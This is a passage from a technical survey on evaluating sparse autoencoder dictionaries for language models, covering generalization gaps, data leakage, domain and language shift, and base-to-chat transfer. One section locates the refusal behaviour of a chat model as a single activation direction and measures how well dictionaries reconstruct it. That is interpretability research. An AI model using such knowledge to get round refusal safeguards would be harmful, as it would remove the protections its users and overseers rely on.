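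A rough estimate of the gap comes from ordinary regression. Hold the encoder fixed, so that the latent values at every token are given. Fitting the decoder then means choosing, for each of the $n$ coordinates of the activation vector, $m$ coefficients that best predict that coordinate from the $m$ latent values across $N$ tokens. With independent noise and $N$ much larger than $m$, least squares brings the training error below the true noise level by a fraction $m/N$, and the error on new data lies above it by about the same fraction. The relative gap is therefore

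$$\frac{\text{error on new text} - \text{error on training text}}{\text{error on training text}} \approx \frac{2m}{N}.$$

For 16,384 latents and 4 billion tokens, the estimated gap is 0.0008%. The estimate leaves out the encoder, which also adapts to the training data, so the real gap could well be larger, but even a gap a thousand times larger would be under 1%.

The number of epochs doesn't appear in the formula because the formula assumes the best possible fit to the training data. Extra passes let the optimiser get closer to that fit, but how far the fit is from the truth depends on the number of distinct vectors.

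Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder for 100 epochs on a small dataset of activations from an image classifier. Each picture supplied 49 vectors, one for each position in a 7-by-7 grid. The training set was 80% of 10,000 pictures, which gives 392,000 vectors for 8,192 latents, or about 48 per latent, and $2m/N$ is 4.2%. The autoencoder explained 99.78% of the variance on test pictures, so a gap of about 4% of the remaining 0.22% would change the score by about 0.01 of a percentage point.

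*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) goes much further, training on ten examples for 500 epochs. Each example supplies one vector per attention head, so a model with 144 heads, such as GPT-2 small, yields 1,440 vectors, few enough that a dictionary of ordinary width could store them all. The dictionary was meant to find the heads involved in a particular task, which it may do without describing text in general. But its reconstruction error on those ten examples would be very weak evidence of its error on other text.

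### How often each latent fires

An average over all tokens can hide problems with individual latents. If L0 is 100, a run of $N$ tokens produces $100N$ firings, and dividing by the number of latents, $m$, gives the average per latent. The table applies this to the narrowest and widest Gemma Scope dictionaries. The L0 of 100 is an assumption, since Lieberum and colleagues released several sparsity levels at each width.

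| Dictionary | Training tokens | Average firings per latent | Firings of a latent active once in 10 million tokens | $2m/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents | 4 billion | 24.4 million | 400 | 0.0008% |
| 1,048,576 latents | 16 billion | 1.5 million | 1,600 | 0.013% |

The wide dictionary has 64 times as many latents but was trained on only four times as many tokens, so its average latent has a sixteenth as much data. That is still a million and a half examples, which is plenty for fitting one direction.

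The average doesn't describe the typical latent well, though, because a handful of latents that fire on most tokens can account for a large share of the total. Gao and colleagues also note that the proportion of latents that stop firing altogether during training increases with the autoencoder's size.

A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens has 400 examples in the smaller run. The regression estimate can be applied to each latent separately. If a latent fires $F$ times at roughly equal strength, its contribution to the gap on the tokens where it fires is about $2/F$ of the error there, or 0.5% for 400 firings and 10% for 20. The encoder probably overfits more than the decoder. In Gemma 2 2B, the encoder row for the latent with 400 examples has 2,304 weights, so accidental features of those 400 passages could affect when the latent fires, although the billions of tokens on which it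 should not fire also constrain the weights.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. To revive dead latents, an auxiliary loss trains them to reconstruct what the active ones missed. A latent that fires at random once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37% ($e^{-1}$) chance of not firing in any given stretch of that length, so it will repeatedly count as dead. The auxiliary loss may then pull a rare but useful latent away from its concept between firings.

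A standard evaluation would not detect any of this. Lieberum and colleagues computed their scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 2.1 million tokens in all. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens has about a 19% chance of firing in a sample that size. Collecting a hundred firings would take a billion tokens, so an evaluator who cares about rare latents has to search for text that activates them and score that text separately.

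### What the sample-complexity bounds guarantee

Mathematicians studied this question well before anyone trained a dictionary on a language model. Sample-complexity theory asks how many examples are needed before the average error on a training sample must be close to the expected error on new data. Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, considered vectors of length one. Let $h(\mathbf{x})$ be the distance from $\mathbf{x}$ to the nearest combination of dictionary directions whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most $\lambda$. With probability at least $1 - e^{-u}$ over the choice of $N$ independent training vectors, every dictionary of $m$ unit-length directions satisfies

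$$\mathbb{E}\,h \;\le\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}\,h + \sqrt{\frac{nm\,\ln(4\sqrt{N}\lambda)}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{u}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{4}{N}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average over the training sample. The last two terms are negligible at this scale. The first depends mainly on $nm/N$, the number of decoder weights per training vector.

Suppose $n = 2{,}304$ and $\lambda = 10$, the sum of 100 latents with values of 0.1. If their directions are at right angles, these latents make a vector of length one. With 16,384 latents and 4 billion tokens, the first term is 0.26. With 1,048,576 latents and 16 billion tokens, it is 1.08, which is too large to guarantee anything because setting all coefficients to zero already gives an error of 1. Reducing the term to 0.01 for the 16,384-latent dictionary would take about 3.4 trillion tokens.

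These numbers are far larger than the regression estimate because the inequality has to hold for every possible dictionary at once and for any distribution of unit vectors. Real training is presumably nowhere near this worst case. However, two of the theory's assumptions are too optimistic. It assumes that the vectors are independent, although those from neighbouring tokens are not, and that each new vector is given the best possible coefficients. An SAE computes its coefficients with one pass through a trained encoder, which can be inaccurate on new text even if the dictionary directions are good.

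Vainsencher and colleagues also prove a version for combinations of exactly $k$ directions, which is closer to TopK. It requires each direction's overlaps (absolute inner products) with any $k-1$ others to sum to less than 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average overlap of about 0.017, so a direction's overlaps with 99 others typically sum to 1.6, and the worst set sums to more. The condition therefore fails with 100 active latents, even for a random dictionary.

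Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, obtain a similar rate, $\sqrt{\log N / N}$, for a wider range of penalties and distributions. They no longer require vectors of length one, but their bound grows roughly as $R^2$ for vectors within a ball of radius $R$, so a few massive activations would make an already weak guarantee much weaker. Their result also implies that the dictionary that fits the sample best is worse for the source than the ideal dictionary by at most twice the bound.

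Held-out text gives a much tighter guarantee because the dictionary is fixed before it is tested on that text, so the bound doesn't have to cover every dictionary that training might have produced. If each of 2,048 independent sequences gets a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts their average within 0.03 of the true mean with 95% confidence. The guarantee from 2 million held-out tokens can therefore be tighter than the one general theory gives for 4 billion training tokens. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) instead use frozen SAEs to bound the language model's own loss on new sequences. They concede that a plain Hoeffding bound would be numerically tighter, but prefer theirs because it relates generalization to the number of latents in use.

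### How a split can still leak

All of this assumes that the held-out text is separate from the training text. Researchers need to assign whole documents to the training or test set before cutting long ones into passages. Otherwise, one chapter of a book can end up in the training set and the next in the test set.

Splitting the data by document can leave copies of the same passage in both the training and held-out sets. If a fraction $q$ of held-out tokens comes from passages that also occur in the training text, the measured gap shrinks to about $1-q$ times its real size, so 10% duplication turns a gap of 0.020 into 0.018. This hardly affects the average score, but it matters much more for rare latents. If a latent fires 400 times, for example, all of those firings could be on copies of one licence notice. The latent would then look excellent on a held-out set that contains the same notice,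 though it might never fire on anything else.

If a researcher uses test-set scores to pick the best of 12 dictionaries, the 'winning' score will tend to be too high. If all 12 are equally good and each score has independent sampling noise with standard deviation $s$, the best score will be too high by about $1.6s$ on average. With millions of test tokens $s$ is small, so the bias is usually slight. It grows with the number of settings tried and with noisier measures, such as the accuracy of a probe on a few hundred examples.

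Reusing test data to pick latents has a similar effect. Sharma ranked latents by their activation on test pictures and selected eight that looked interpretable, then removed each one and measured the effect on the same 50 patches that had activated it most. This doesn't affect the reconstruction score, but the removal effects describe only those patches, not the whole test set.

The evaluator should also cut new text the same way as the training text. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) trained its dictionaries on about 2 billion tokens of The Pile, taken from the first 128 tokens of random documents. Text from the middle of a new Pile document has a much longer context before it, so a worse score there could reflect its position in the document rather than memorization.

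Finally, text held out from a dictionary's training may still have been in the language model's training data. Pythia, a family of small open models popular in this research, was trained on The Pile, so most Pile text held out from a Pythia dictionary was also used to train Pythia. If the model has memorised a passage, it predicts the next words with unusual confidence, and splicing in a slightly wrong activation may disrupt those predictions. Delta loss on such a passage could then differ from delta loss on text the model wasn't trained on. This doesn't invalidate the comparison between the dictionary's training text and held-out text, because both may contain memorised passages. But it limits how well the score predicts delta loss on documents written after the model was trained.

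Sharma's test pictures avoid this problem because they were new to both the classifier and the dictionary. But the classifier had been fine-tuned on the training pictures, so if the dictionary did worse on the test pictures, either network could be the cause.

### What published evaluations score

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, has an unusually careful design. The method adds a second term to the training loss, so that linear probes refitted on the reconstructions make nearly the same predictions as probes fitted on the original activations. The dictionaries were for GPT-2 small, and the text came from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages. Deshpande used separate ranges of the token stream for separate purposes:

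- 180–185 million for choosing the weight of the new term and other design choices
- 190–195 million for the main evaluation, after that weight was fixed
- 200–210 million for tests with the dictionary spliced into the model, opened only after the metric, the margin for success and the sample size were settled

Deshpande had already used the range from 195 to 200 million for one diagnostic check of splicing, so he or she used fresh text for the final test. The mean and scale used to normalise activations came from calibration data for training, which keeps the test text out of the pre-processing. Ranges like these split documents only at the boundaries, but they don't remove near-copies that occur in two places.

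Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, trained SAEs on the training portion of The Pile until convergence and scored them on random batches from its validation portion. Using an existing split has the added advantage that the validation text is also new to the language model, provided that the model's developers kept to the same split.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, tie each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction. Like SAEBench, they train on The Pile (50 million tokens in their case) and score reconstruction on OpenWebText, which combines two changes in one number. In the notation of the first section,

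$$S(\text{OpenWebText}) - S(\text{Pile, training}) = \underbrace{S(\text{Pile, new}) - S(\text{Pile, training})}_{\text{generalization gap}} + \underbrace{S(\text{OpenWebText}) - S(\text{Pile, new})}_{\text{change of source}}.$$

The middle score, on new Pile text, would separate them. The Pile and OpenWebText also overlap somewhat, since The Pile includes OpenWebText2, a larger collection of pages gathered in a similar way. The overlap probably does little harm here, because the 50-million-token sample is well under a thousandth of The Pile, so few OpenWebText pages can have a copy in it.

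Any overlap between Gemma Scope's 2,048 evaluation sequences and its training text would make little difference to the averages, because in single-pass training the dictionary would have been trained on each of their vectors only once among billions. An evaluation function that takes the next batches from the training stream returns a nearly held-out score in a single-pass run, but a training score if the stream restarts from the beginning, and its output may not show which of the two it is.

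### Measured gaps

Few papers measure the generalization gap directly. Doing so requires scoring the same dictionary on both training text and unseen text, but papers generally report reconstruction on only one body of text. Sharma, for instance, gives the explained variance for test pictures but not for training pictures, even though the comparison would be most interesting after 100 epochs on a small dataset.

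Deshpande's sparsity figures come closest to a comparison between training text and unseen text from the same source. The BatchTopK dictionaries trained with an average of exactly 32 active latents per token. On reserved text, those with the ordinary loss had an L0 between 30.95 and 31.27, which is 2% to 3% lower. Either the new text or the encoder's switch from a batch-wide count to a fixed threshold could account for the difference. At most, this suggests that L0 doesn't change much on new text from the same source.

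In the same experiment, Deshpande chose the smallest weight that reduced the distortion of probe predictions by at least 10% on the tuning range. If that choice had mostly exploited noise, the reduction should have shrunk on fresh text, but it was 10.6%, 11.4% and 10.8% in three new runs. These results show no sign of a large selection effect, although the comparison is imperfect because the new runs trained on four times as many tokens as the tuning runs.

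An ordinary evaluation of a large single-pass dictionary would probably be too noisy to detect a gap in error between training text and unseen text. Suppose the squared error varies between tokens with a standard deviation of half its mean. On 2.1 million independent tokens, the average has a relative standard error of about 0.035%, which is more than the estimated gap for either Gemma Scope dictionary. Correlation between neighbouring tokens makes the real uncertainty larger. Scoring individual latents on training and held-out documents would be a more sensitive test, particularly for rare latents.

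Evaluation mistakes can easily be larger than the effect being measured. *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* announced a set of dictionaries for the small model Pythia-70m and the code that trained them. It now carries a correction saying that the true MSE figures were much lower than those originally reported.

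## Other domains, languages and text formats

Scores change much more when the text comes from a different source, even if the language model stays the same. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B on English educational web pages. It explained 71.9% of the variance on general web text of that kind, 57.1% on chemistry texts and 34.8% on Japanese. The dictionary probably has few latents for what the new text contains, since memorization can't account for drops this large.

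### Why a concept can lack a latent

Suppose concept $i$ appears on a fraction $p_i$ of the training tokens, and a latent for it would reduce the squared error on those tokens by $a_i$ on average. The latent then lowers the average training error by $p_i a_i$. If the concepts don't overlap, a dictionary with $m$ latents gets the lowest error by representing the $m$ concepts with the largest $p_i a_i$.

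A sports concept might appear on 1% of web tokens with $a = 0.2$, and a medical concept on 0.01% with $a = 0.5$. Latents for them would reduce the average error on web text by 0.002 and 0.00005, a 40-fold difference in favor of the sports concept. On clinical notes the two frequencies might be reversed, and the medical latent would then reduce the error 250 times as much as the sports latent. But the dictionary is already fixed after training on web text, and it has a latent for the sports concept rather than the medical one.

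If none of the other latents overlaps with the medical concept enough to fire, the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error. If several overlap with it a little, the encoder may spread it over all of them, so that no single latent represents it.

In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model could list every London borough, but a dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025, *Resurrecting the Salmon*). *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites a rule of thumb from the same work that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary with a billion latents.

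*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared GPT-2 small dictionaries trained on different text, counting a latent as matched if the other dictionary had a latent with a sufficiently similar decoder direction. Only 6% of latents matched between a dictionary trained on TinyStories (simple children's stories) and one trained on RedPajama (a broad web collection). Between The Pile and RedPajama, which are more alike, 29% matched. The baseline for these figures is about 55%, the match rate for two dictionaries of 12,288 latents that differed only in their random seed. Changing the text therefore lowers the match rate considerably, but many latents fail to match even when the text is the same.

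### Scores by subject and language

Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss for their Gemma 2 dictionaries on several validation subsets of The Pile. It was lowest on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of generated maths problems, and highest on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suggest that the loss is low on the maths text because it is formulaic, and high on Europarl because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text.

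The Europarl result fits the account above, but the maths result doesn't show that the dictionaries have good latents for mathematics. When a model is nearly certain of the next token, even a poor reconstruction may do little damage. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens and the correct one's logit is higher by $g$, so that the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-g})$. If splicing reduces $g$ from 8 to 7, the loss rises by about 0.0006 nats. If it reduces $g$ from 1 to 0, the loss rises by 0.38 nats, about 660 times as much, though $g$ has fallen by the same amount. Formulaic text has many tokens that the model predicts with near certainty. Splicing also does little damage when the model can't work out the answer to a problem, because there is little correct computation to disrupt. To find out whether the latents capture mathematics, one would have to look at tokens that the model gets right by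 doing some mathematics.

Delta loss is also hard to compare between languages, because it is measured in nats per token and tokenizers often split non-English words into more pieces. A delta loss of 0.1 nats per token is 0.13 nats per word at 1.3 tokens per word, and 0.25 nats per word at 2.5 tokens per word. The damage on Europarl may therefore be worse per word than the per-token comparison suggests.

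Koriagin and colleagues report figures for several languages. On general text, their Qwen dictionary explained 71.9% of the variance with an L0 of 50.

| Language | Explained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 56.8% | 48 |
| German | 55.9% | 52 |
| Italian | 54.3% | 53 |
| Portuguese | 53.2% | 54 |
| Polish | 51.0% | 52 |
| Russian | 45.5% | 57 |
| Japanese | 34.8% | 58 |

The two languages with the worst scores don't use the Latin alphabet. They also have the highest L0, so the dictionary activates more latents on them but explains less of the variance. On chemistry, L0 fell to 47 and explained variance dropped by almost 15 percentage points. This matches the earlier toy example, where a lower L0 came from missing features. L0 therefore isn't much use as a warning sign, since it rose on some unfamiliar texts and fell on others while reconstruction got worse on all of them.

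The language effect also depends heavily on the dictionary, so the loss measured for one dictionary is a poor guide to the loss for another on the same language. Koriagin and colleagues ran the same test with a public dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B from the Llama Scope project. The dictionary explained 67.2% of the variance on general text and 65.7% on Russian, a loss of 1.5 percentage points, much smaller than Qwen's 26.4. The two dictionaries differ in language model, training text and training method, and any of these could be responsible.

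They describe their downstream measure as a change in cross-entropy, but the values look like the spliced model's cross-entropy itself: 2.385 on general text, 0.935 on chemistry and 4.716 on Russian for Qwen. If so, the low chemistry value mostly means that the chemistry text is easy to predict. Two dictionaries can still be compared on the same text, because the original model's loss cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. An improved dictionary lowered the Russian value from 4.716 to 2.060. Unless splicing in that dictionary made the model better than the original, the general dictionary's delta loss on Russian must have been at least 2.66 nats per token, which is very large.

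### Position, wrappers and typos

Reconstruction error also depends on how much text precedes a token. Lieberum and colleagues plotted it by token position for dictionaries with 131,000 latents in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, excluding special tokens. Error was close to zero at the start and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. For attention outputs it was essentially flat after 100 tokens, while for the residual stream it levelled off more gradually. For MLP outputs it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. They guess that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text, whereas MLP layers do more local work, such as recognising short word sequences. Delta loss also seemed slightly lower on the first few tokens, but it was too noisy for a firm conclusion.

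Passage length can change a dictionary's average error even when the error at each position stays the same. Suppose the error is half its final level for the first 30 tokens and constant after that. The average is then 88% of the final level in passages of 128 tokens and 98.5% in passages of 1,024. The dictionary would appear to have about 10% less error on the short passages, only because a larger share of their tokens is near the start. Comparing tokens at the same positions avoids the problem.

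*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran altered versions of 1,000 prompts through 27 public dictionaries for models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. For every prompt, changing the context or wrapper (the text placed around it) shifted the active latents more than local edits did, averaged over the dictionaries. The experiment examined which latents respond, so it doesn't show whether reconstruction got worse. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a chat template has no effect when comparing The Pile with chat transcripts.

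Damaged text has a smaller but measurable effect. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the number of active latents among those classed as insensitive to the prompt rose by up to about 10% as typos accumulated. The number also rose in Llama 3.1 8B when 75% of the words were corrupted.

### A missing concept behind acceptable averages

Refusal is the clearest example of an important concept missing from a dictionary that passes the usual tests. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, and in many of them a single direction in the residual stream largely controls this behaviour. A dictionary for such a model should represent that direction with a few recognisable latents.

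Researchers trained two ReLU dictionaries on the middle-layer residual stream of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using text from The Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, and all other settings were identical. The researchers also put the Pile documents into the model's chat format, so that the formatting couldn't explain a difference between the dictionaries. They then scored both dictionaries on both datasets.

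| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 | 97.1% |
| The Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 | 95.1% |
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 | 96.2% |
| LMSYS | The Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 | 93.7% |

Each dictionary does worse on the other's text and uses more latents there. For the Pile dictionary, delta loss rises by 79% on the conversations, but loss recovered falls by only two percentage points because zero ablation does so much damage on both texts. Someone who saw only the second row might well conclude that the dictionary was good enough for chat. (The scores come from just 20 passages of 2,048 tokens per text, so small differences between rows don't mean much.)

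The refusal test gave a very different picture. The researchers took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the activation at the last token of each. The refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ is the mean activation for the harmful instructions minus the mean for the harmless ones. Doing the same with the dictionary's reconstructions gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_i \mu_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

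where $\mu_i$ is the difference in latent $i$'s mean value between the two groups. The decoder's bias cancels out. Both the angle between $\mathbf{r}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and the relative squared error favoured the LMSYS dictionary clearly.

To test sparsity, they kept only the $k$ latents with the largest $|\mu_i|$ and used linear regression to reconstruct $\mathbf{r}$ from their directions. One latent from the LMSYS dictionary reconstructed $\mathbf{r}$ better than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary.

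The latents in the LMSYS dictionary were also easier to recognise. Its top two, with $\mu_i$ of 1.55 and 0.92, fired on the control tokens at the end of harmful requests, and the second often did so when the request involved sexual content. The third had a coefficient of −0.79 and fired at the end of harmless instructions. The Pile dictionary had a similar latent for harmless instructions, but its largest coefficient was for a latent that often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next largest was for one that fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers inspected these latents only briefly. They suspect that the Pile dictionary has a general latent for harm because harmful text is much more common in The Pile than harmful instructions are.

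The averages could miss this because the affected tokens are rare. Suppose the refusal concept accounts for 30% of the variance on the last token of an instruction, and such tokens make up one in 500. If all tokens had equal variance, losing the concept entirely would lower average explained variance by about 0.06 percentage points. That drop would be too small to distinguish from noise in any evaluation that averages over ordinary conversation.

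The experiment used one small model and one dictionary per dataset, so the exact 32-to-1 ratio may not hold elsewhere. A wider dictionary trained on The Pile might also have included a proper refusal latent. Still, the comparison isolates the effect of the training text well, and the text seemed to matter more than the model version. The dictionary trained on the base model with LMSYS text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with The Pile.

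### Training on the domain

If the training text lacks a concept, one remedy is to train on text that has it. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU dictionaries on medical questions and answers for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. On medical text, these dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries at every sparsity level and scored higher on loss recovered. The Gemma Scope dictionaries had 80 to 330 times as much training data.

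They also looked at what the general dictionaries left out. If a dictionary lacks a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length one, its error includes $(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$, which is a linear function of the activation $\mathbf{x}$, so a linear map should be able to predict part of the error from $\mathbf{x}$. A linear map did predict part of Gemma Scope's error, and it predicted less of the medical dictionaries' error. This supports the idea that the general dictionaries were missing directions, rather than just inaccurately representing the ones they had.

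The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because training used 49 million of the medical dataset's roughly 50 million tokens, which left almost nothing to hold out. The widest dictionary, with about a million latents, had 47 training tokens per latent. The regression estimate from the previous section puts its gap at 4.3% of the error, or less than one percentage point of explained variance if the dictionary leaves 20% unexplained, though the estimate is least reliable with so few tokens per latent. For 16,384 latents the estimate is 0.07%, so memorization is unlikely to explain the advantage of the narrow dictionaries.

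More seriously, about 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, all put into a uniform format. A dictionary trained on them would learn the style of exam questions as well as the medicine, so its advantage might be smaller on clinical notes. O'Neill and colleagues also report no score on general text, so we don't know how much performance the dictionary loses there by specialising.

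The medical dictionary had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for a laboratory test used to distinguish bacteria, while the Gemma Scope examples included latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". For both dictionaries, a language model's explanations of the listed latents predicted when they fired with F1 scores above 0.9. A high interpretability score for the latents that fire is therefore not evidence that the dictionary has the latents a doctor would want.

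Muhamed and colleagues note that earlier work evaluated dictionaries on subsamples of the training data. They handled test data more carefully, using two separate test sets for physics, one of 4.8 million tokens of arXiv papers and one of 700,000 tokens of physics instructions. The instructions cover the same subject in a different format, so testing on them can show whether a dictionary has learned physics or only the format of papers.

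Muhamed and colleagues started from a general dictionary for the first-generation Gemma 2B model. They fine-tuned it on 13.9 million tokens retrieved from OpenWebText for their similarity to a 9,200-token seed of arXiv text. At the same sparsity, this gave lower spliced perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) than fine-tuning on all of OpenWebText. Retrieval by word overlap worked reasonably well on arXiv papers but much worse on instructions, while retrieval by similarity of meaning worked better on both.

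They also tried training on the seed text for multiple passes. This improved the score on arXiv papers but worsened it on physics instructions, so the change would have looked like an improvement if they had tested only on arXiv papers. The result also extends the earlier point about held-out text, since unseen documents from the same source can't reveal overfitting to a format they all share.

### What specialisation costs on the original text

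Koriagin and colleagues tested their method, SAE Boost, on both the new domain and general text. It leaves the general dictionary unchanged and trains a second, smaller one to predict the general dictionary's error $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ on the new domain. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second dictionary has 1,024 latents, of which about five are active per token, and trains on a billion tokens. It has no decoder bias, so it adds zero when none of its latents fire.

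They compared this with fine-tuning the whole general dictionary on the domain. The table gives explained variance for Qwen, with L0 in parentheses. Before any change, the general dictionary scored 0.719 (50) on general text.

| Domain | General dictionary | With boost | Fully fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 (47) | 0.716 (52) | 0.837 (50) | 0.448 (95) |
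| Russian | 0.455 (57) | 0.725 (62) | 0.829 (50) | 0.517 (66) |
| UN debates | 0.693 (56) | 0.774 (61) | 0.850 (50) | 0.515 (81) |

A dictionary's score on the kind of text it was trained on is a poor reference for judging its score on other text. The general dictionary's explained variance is 0.719 on general text and 0.693 on the UN debates, a drop of only 0.026. However, narrow text is easier to represent, so the dictionary should have scored higher on the debates than on general text. A dictionary fine-tuned on the debates reaches 0.850 with fewer active latents, which puts the general dictionary 0.157 below what was achievable.

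The boost closes about half of that shortfall on UN debates and chemistry, and 72% of it on Russian. Having five more active latents explains little of this by itself, since going from five extra latents to ten raised explained variance on UN debates by only 0.007. What the new latents represent matters more. For one about hydrogen chemistry, the latent with the closest direction in the general dictionary was about personal relationships.

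Full fine-tuning gives the best domain scores but makes the dictionary much worse on general text, where L0 rises as high as 95 and explained variance falls by 0.20 to 0.27. The boost changes explained variance and cross-entropy on general text by less than 1% for both the Llama and Qwen dictionaries. Running the chemistry, Russian and UN boosts together lowers explained variance on general text only to between 0.712 and 0.715.

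A boost trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and the interference became minimal only after about 200 million tokens. The domain score alone wouldn't show this loss, so anyone extending a dictionary needs to keep scoring it on the original text too.

### Rotating the old directions

Adding latents makes sense if the concepts are missing. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, start from a different picture, in which new text rotates the directions that the model mainly uses. They take the $r$ directions that carry the most squared length in the new activations, and the $r$ leading directions of the decoder. Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ be the projections onto these two subspaces, and $\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}}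 - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F$ the distance between them. Projecting the new activations onto the decoder's subspace instead of the best one adds an error $E$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; E \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_n}{2}\,\Delta^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the average squared length along the $i$-th strongest direction of the new activations.

In two dimensions with $r = 1$, the two bounds coincide. If $\lambda_1 = 0.9$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the best single direction has an error of 0.1. Rotating it by 30 degrees adds $0.8 \times \sin^2 30° = 0.2$, which triples the error to 0.3.

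The bound concerns projection onto a subspace, whereas a dictionary reconstructs a vector from a few of its decoder directions. With many more latents than dimensions, the decoder's directions can usually span the whole space, and the difficulty is choosing a few that fit. Massive activations could also dominate the leading directions and hide a change in everything else, as they do with explained variance. The theory therefore describes one source of error better than it predicts what an evaluator would measure.

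Lim and colleagues rotate the decoder towards the new subspace and refit it by linear regression, using only unlabelled activations from the new text. The encoder stays fixed, so the same latents fire with the same strengths. On tests of whether the latents account causally for the model's outputs, this method matched or beat every alternative that required training, including full retraining on the new text. A fixed encoder can't start detecting a concept it previously ignored, so this result suggests that missing latents aren't the whole problem. Some of the loss on new text probably comes from latents that fire on the right tokens but have slightly wrong decoder directions.

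## Base-model dictionaries scored on chat models

Instruction tuning changes a model's weights, so even a dictionary's own training text can produce activation vectors unlike those the dictionary was trained on. Most public dictionaries are trained on base models, but many of the behaviours that researchers want to explain belong to chat models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers trained a dictionary on the GPT-4o base model's activations, using documents from its pretraining distribution, and then used it to encode chat conversations in post-trained versions of GPT-4o. Training a new dictionary for every fine-tuned version would avoid relying on this transfer, but it takes a lot of compute.

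### Swapping dictionaries between base and chat models

The first systematic test, in July 2024, covered Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B, each paired with its chat version. For each pair, the researchers trained one dictionary on the base model and one on the chat model, using middle-layer residual stream activations on text from The Pile. The Mistral dictionaries had about 131,000 latents and 800 million training tokens. The Qwen and Gemma dictionaries had 32,768 latents.

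The researchers then scored each dictionary on both models, using 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of The Pile without any chat formatting. They excluded tokens with unusually long activation vectors. These were under 1% of the tokens, but excluding them had a large effect on the scores.

| Dictionary trained on | Scored on | L0 | Explained variance | Squared error | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
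| Mistral chat | Mistral chat | 101 | 69.2% | 1,054 | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Mistral base | Mistral chat | 126 | 60.9% | 1,327 | 0.10 | 98.85% |
| Mistral base | Mistral base | 95 | 68.1% | 1,014 | 0.12 | 98.71% |
| Mistral chat | Mistral base | 72 | 52.6% | 1,502 | 0.28 | 96.82% |
| Qwen chat | Qwen chat | 27 | 76.1% | 198 | 0.43 | 95.75% |
| Qwen base | Qwen chat | 18 | 59.2% | 344 | 0.24 | 97.64% |
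| Qwen base | Qwen base | 22 | 74.4% | 184 | 0.36 | 96.58% |
| Qwen chat | Qwen base | 44 | 69.9% | 217 | 0.38 | 96.47% |

On Mistral's chat model, the base-trained dictionary looks almost as good as the chat-trained one if we go by loss recovered, which differs by only 0.16 percentage points. The raw losses make it clear why. The chat model's loss is 1.70 nats per token, splicing in the base-trained dictionary raises it to 1.80, and zero ablation raises it to 10.37. So

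$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{1.80 - 1.70}{10.37 - 1.70} = 1 - \frac{0.10}{8.67} = 98.85\%.$$

With a denominator of 8.67, an extra 0.02 nats of damage lowers the score by less than a quarter of a percentage point. But the chat-trained dictionary only adds 0.08 nats, so the base-trained dictionary does about 25% more damage. (These losses are rounded. Working back from the percentages gives 0.086 and 0.100, or 16% more.)

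The baseline loss of 10.37 equals $\ln 32{,}000$, the loss from giving each of the 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary the same probability, so the baseline doesn't account for some tokens being more common than others.

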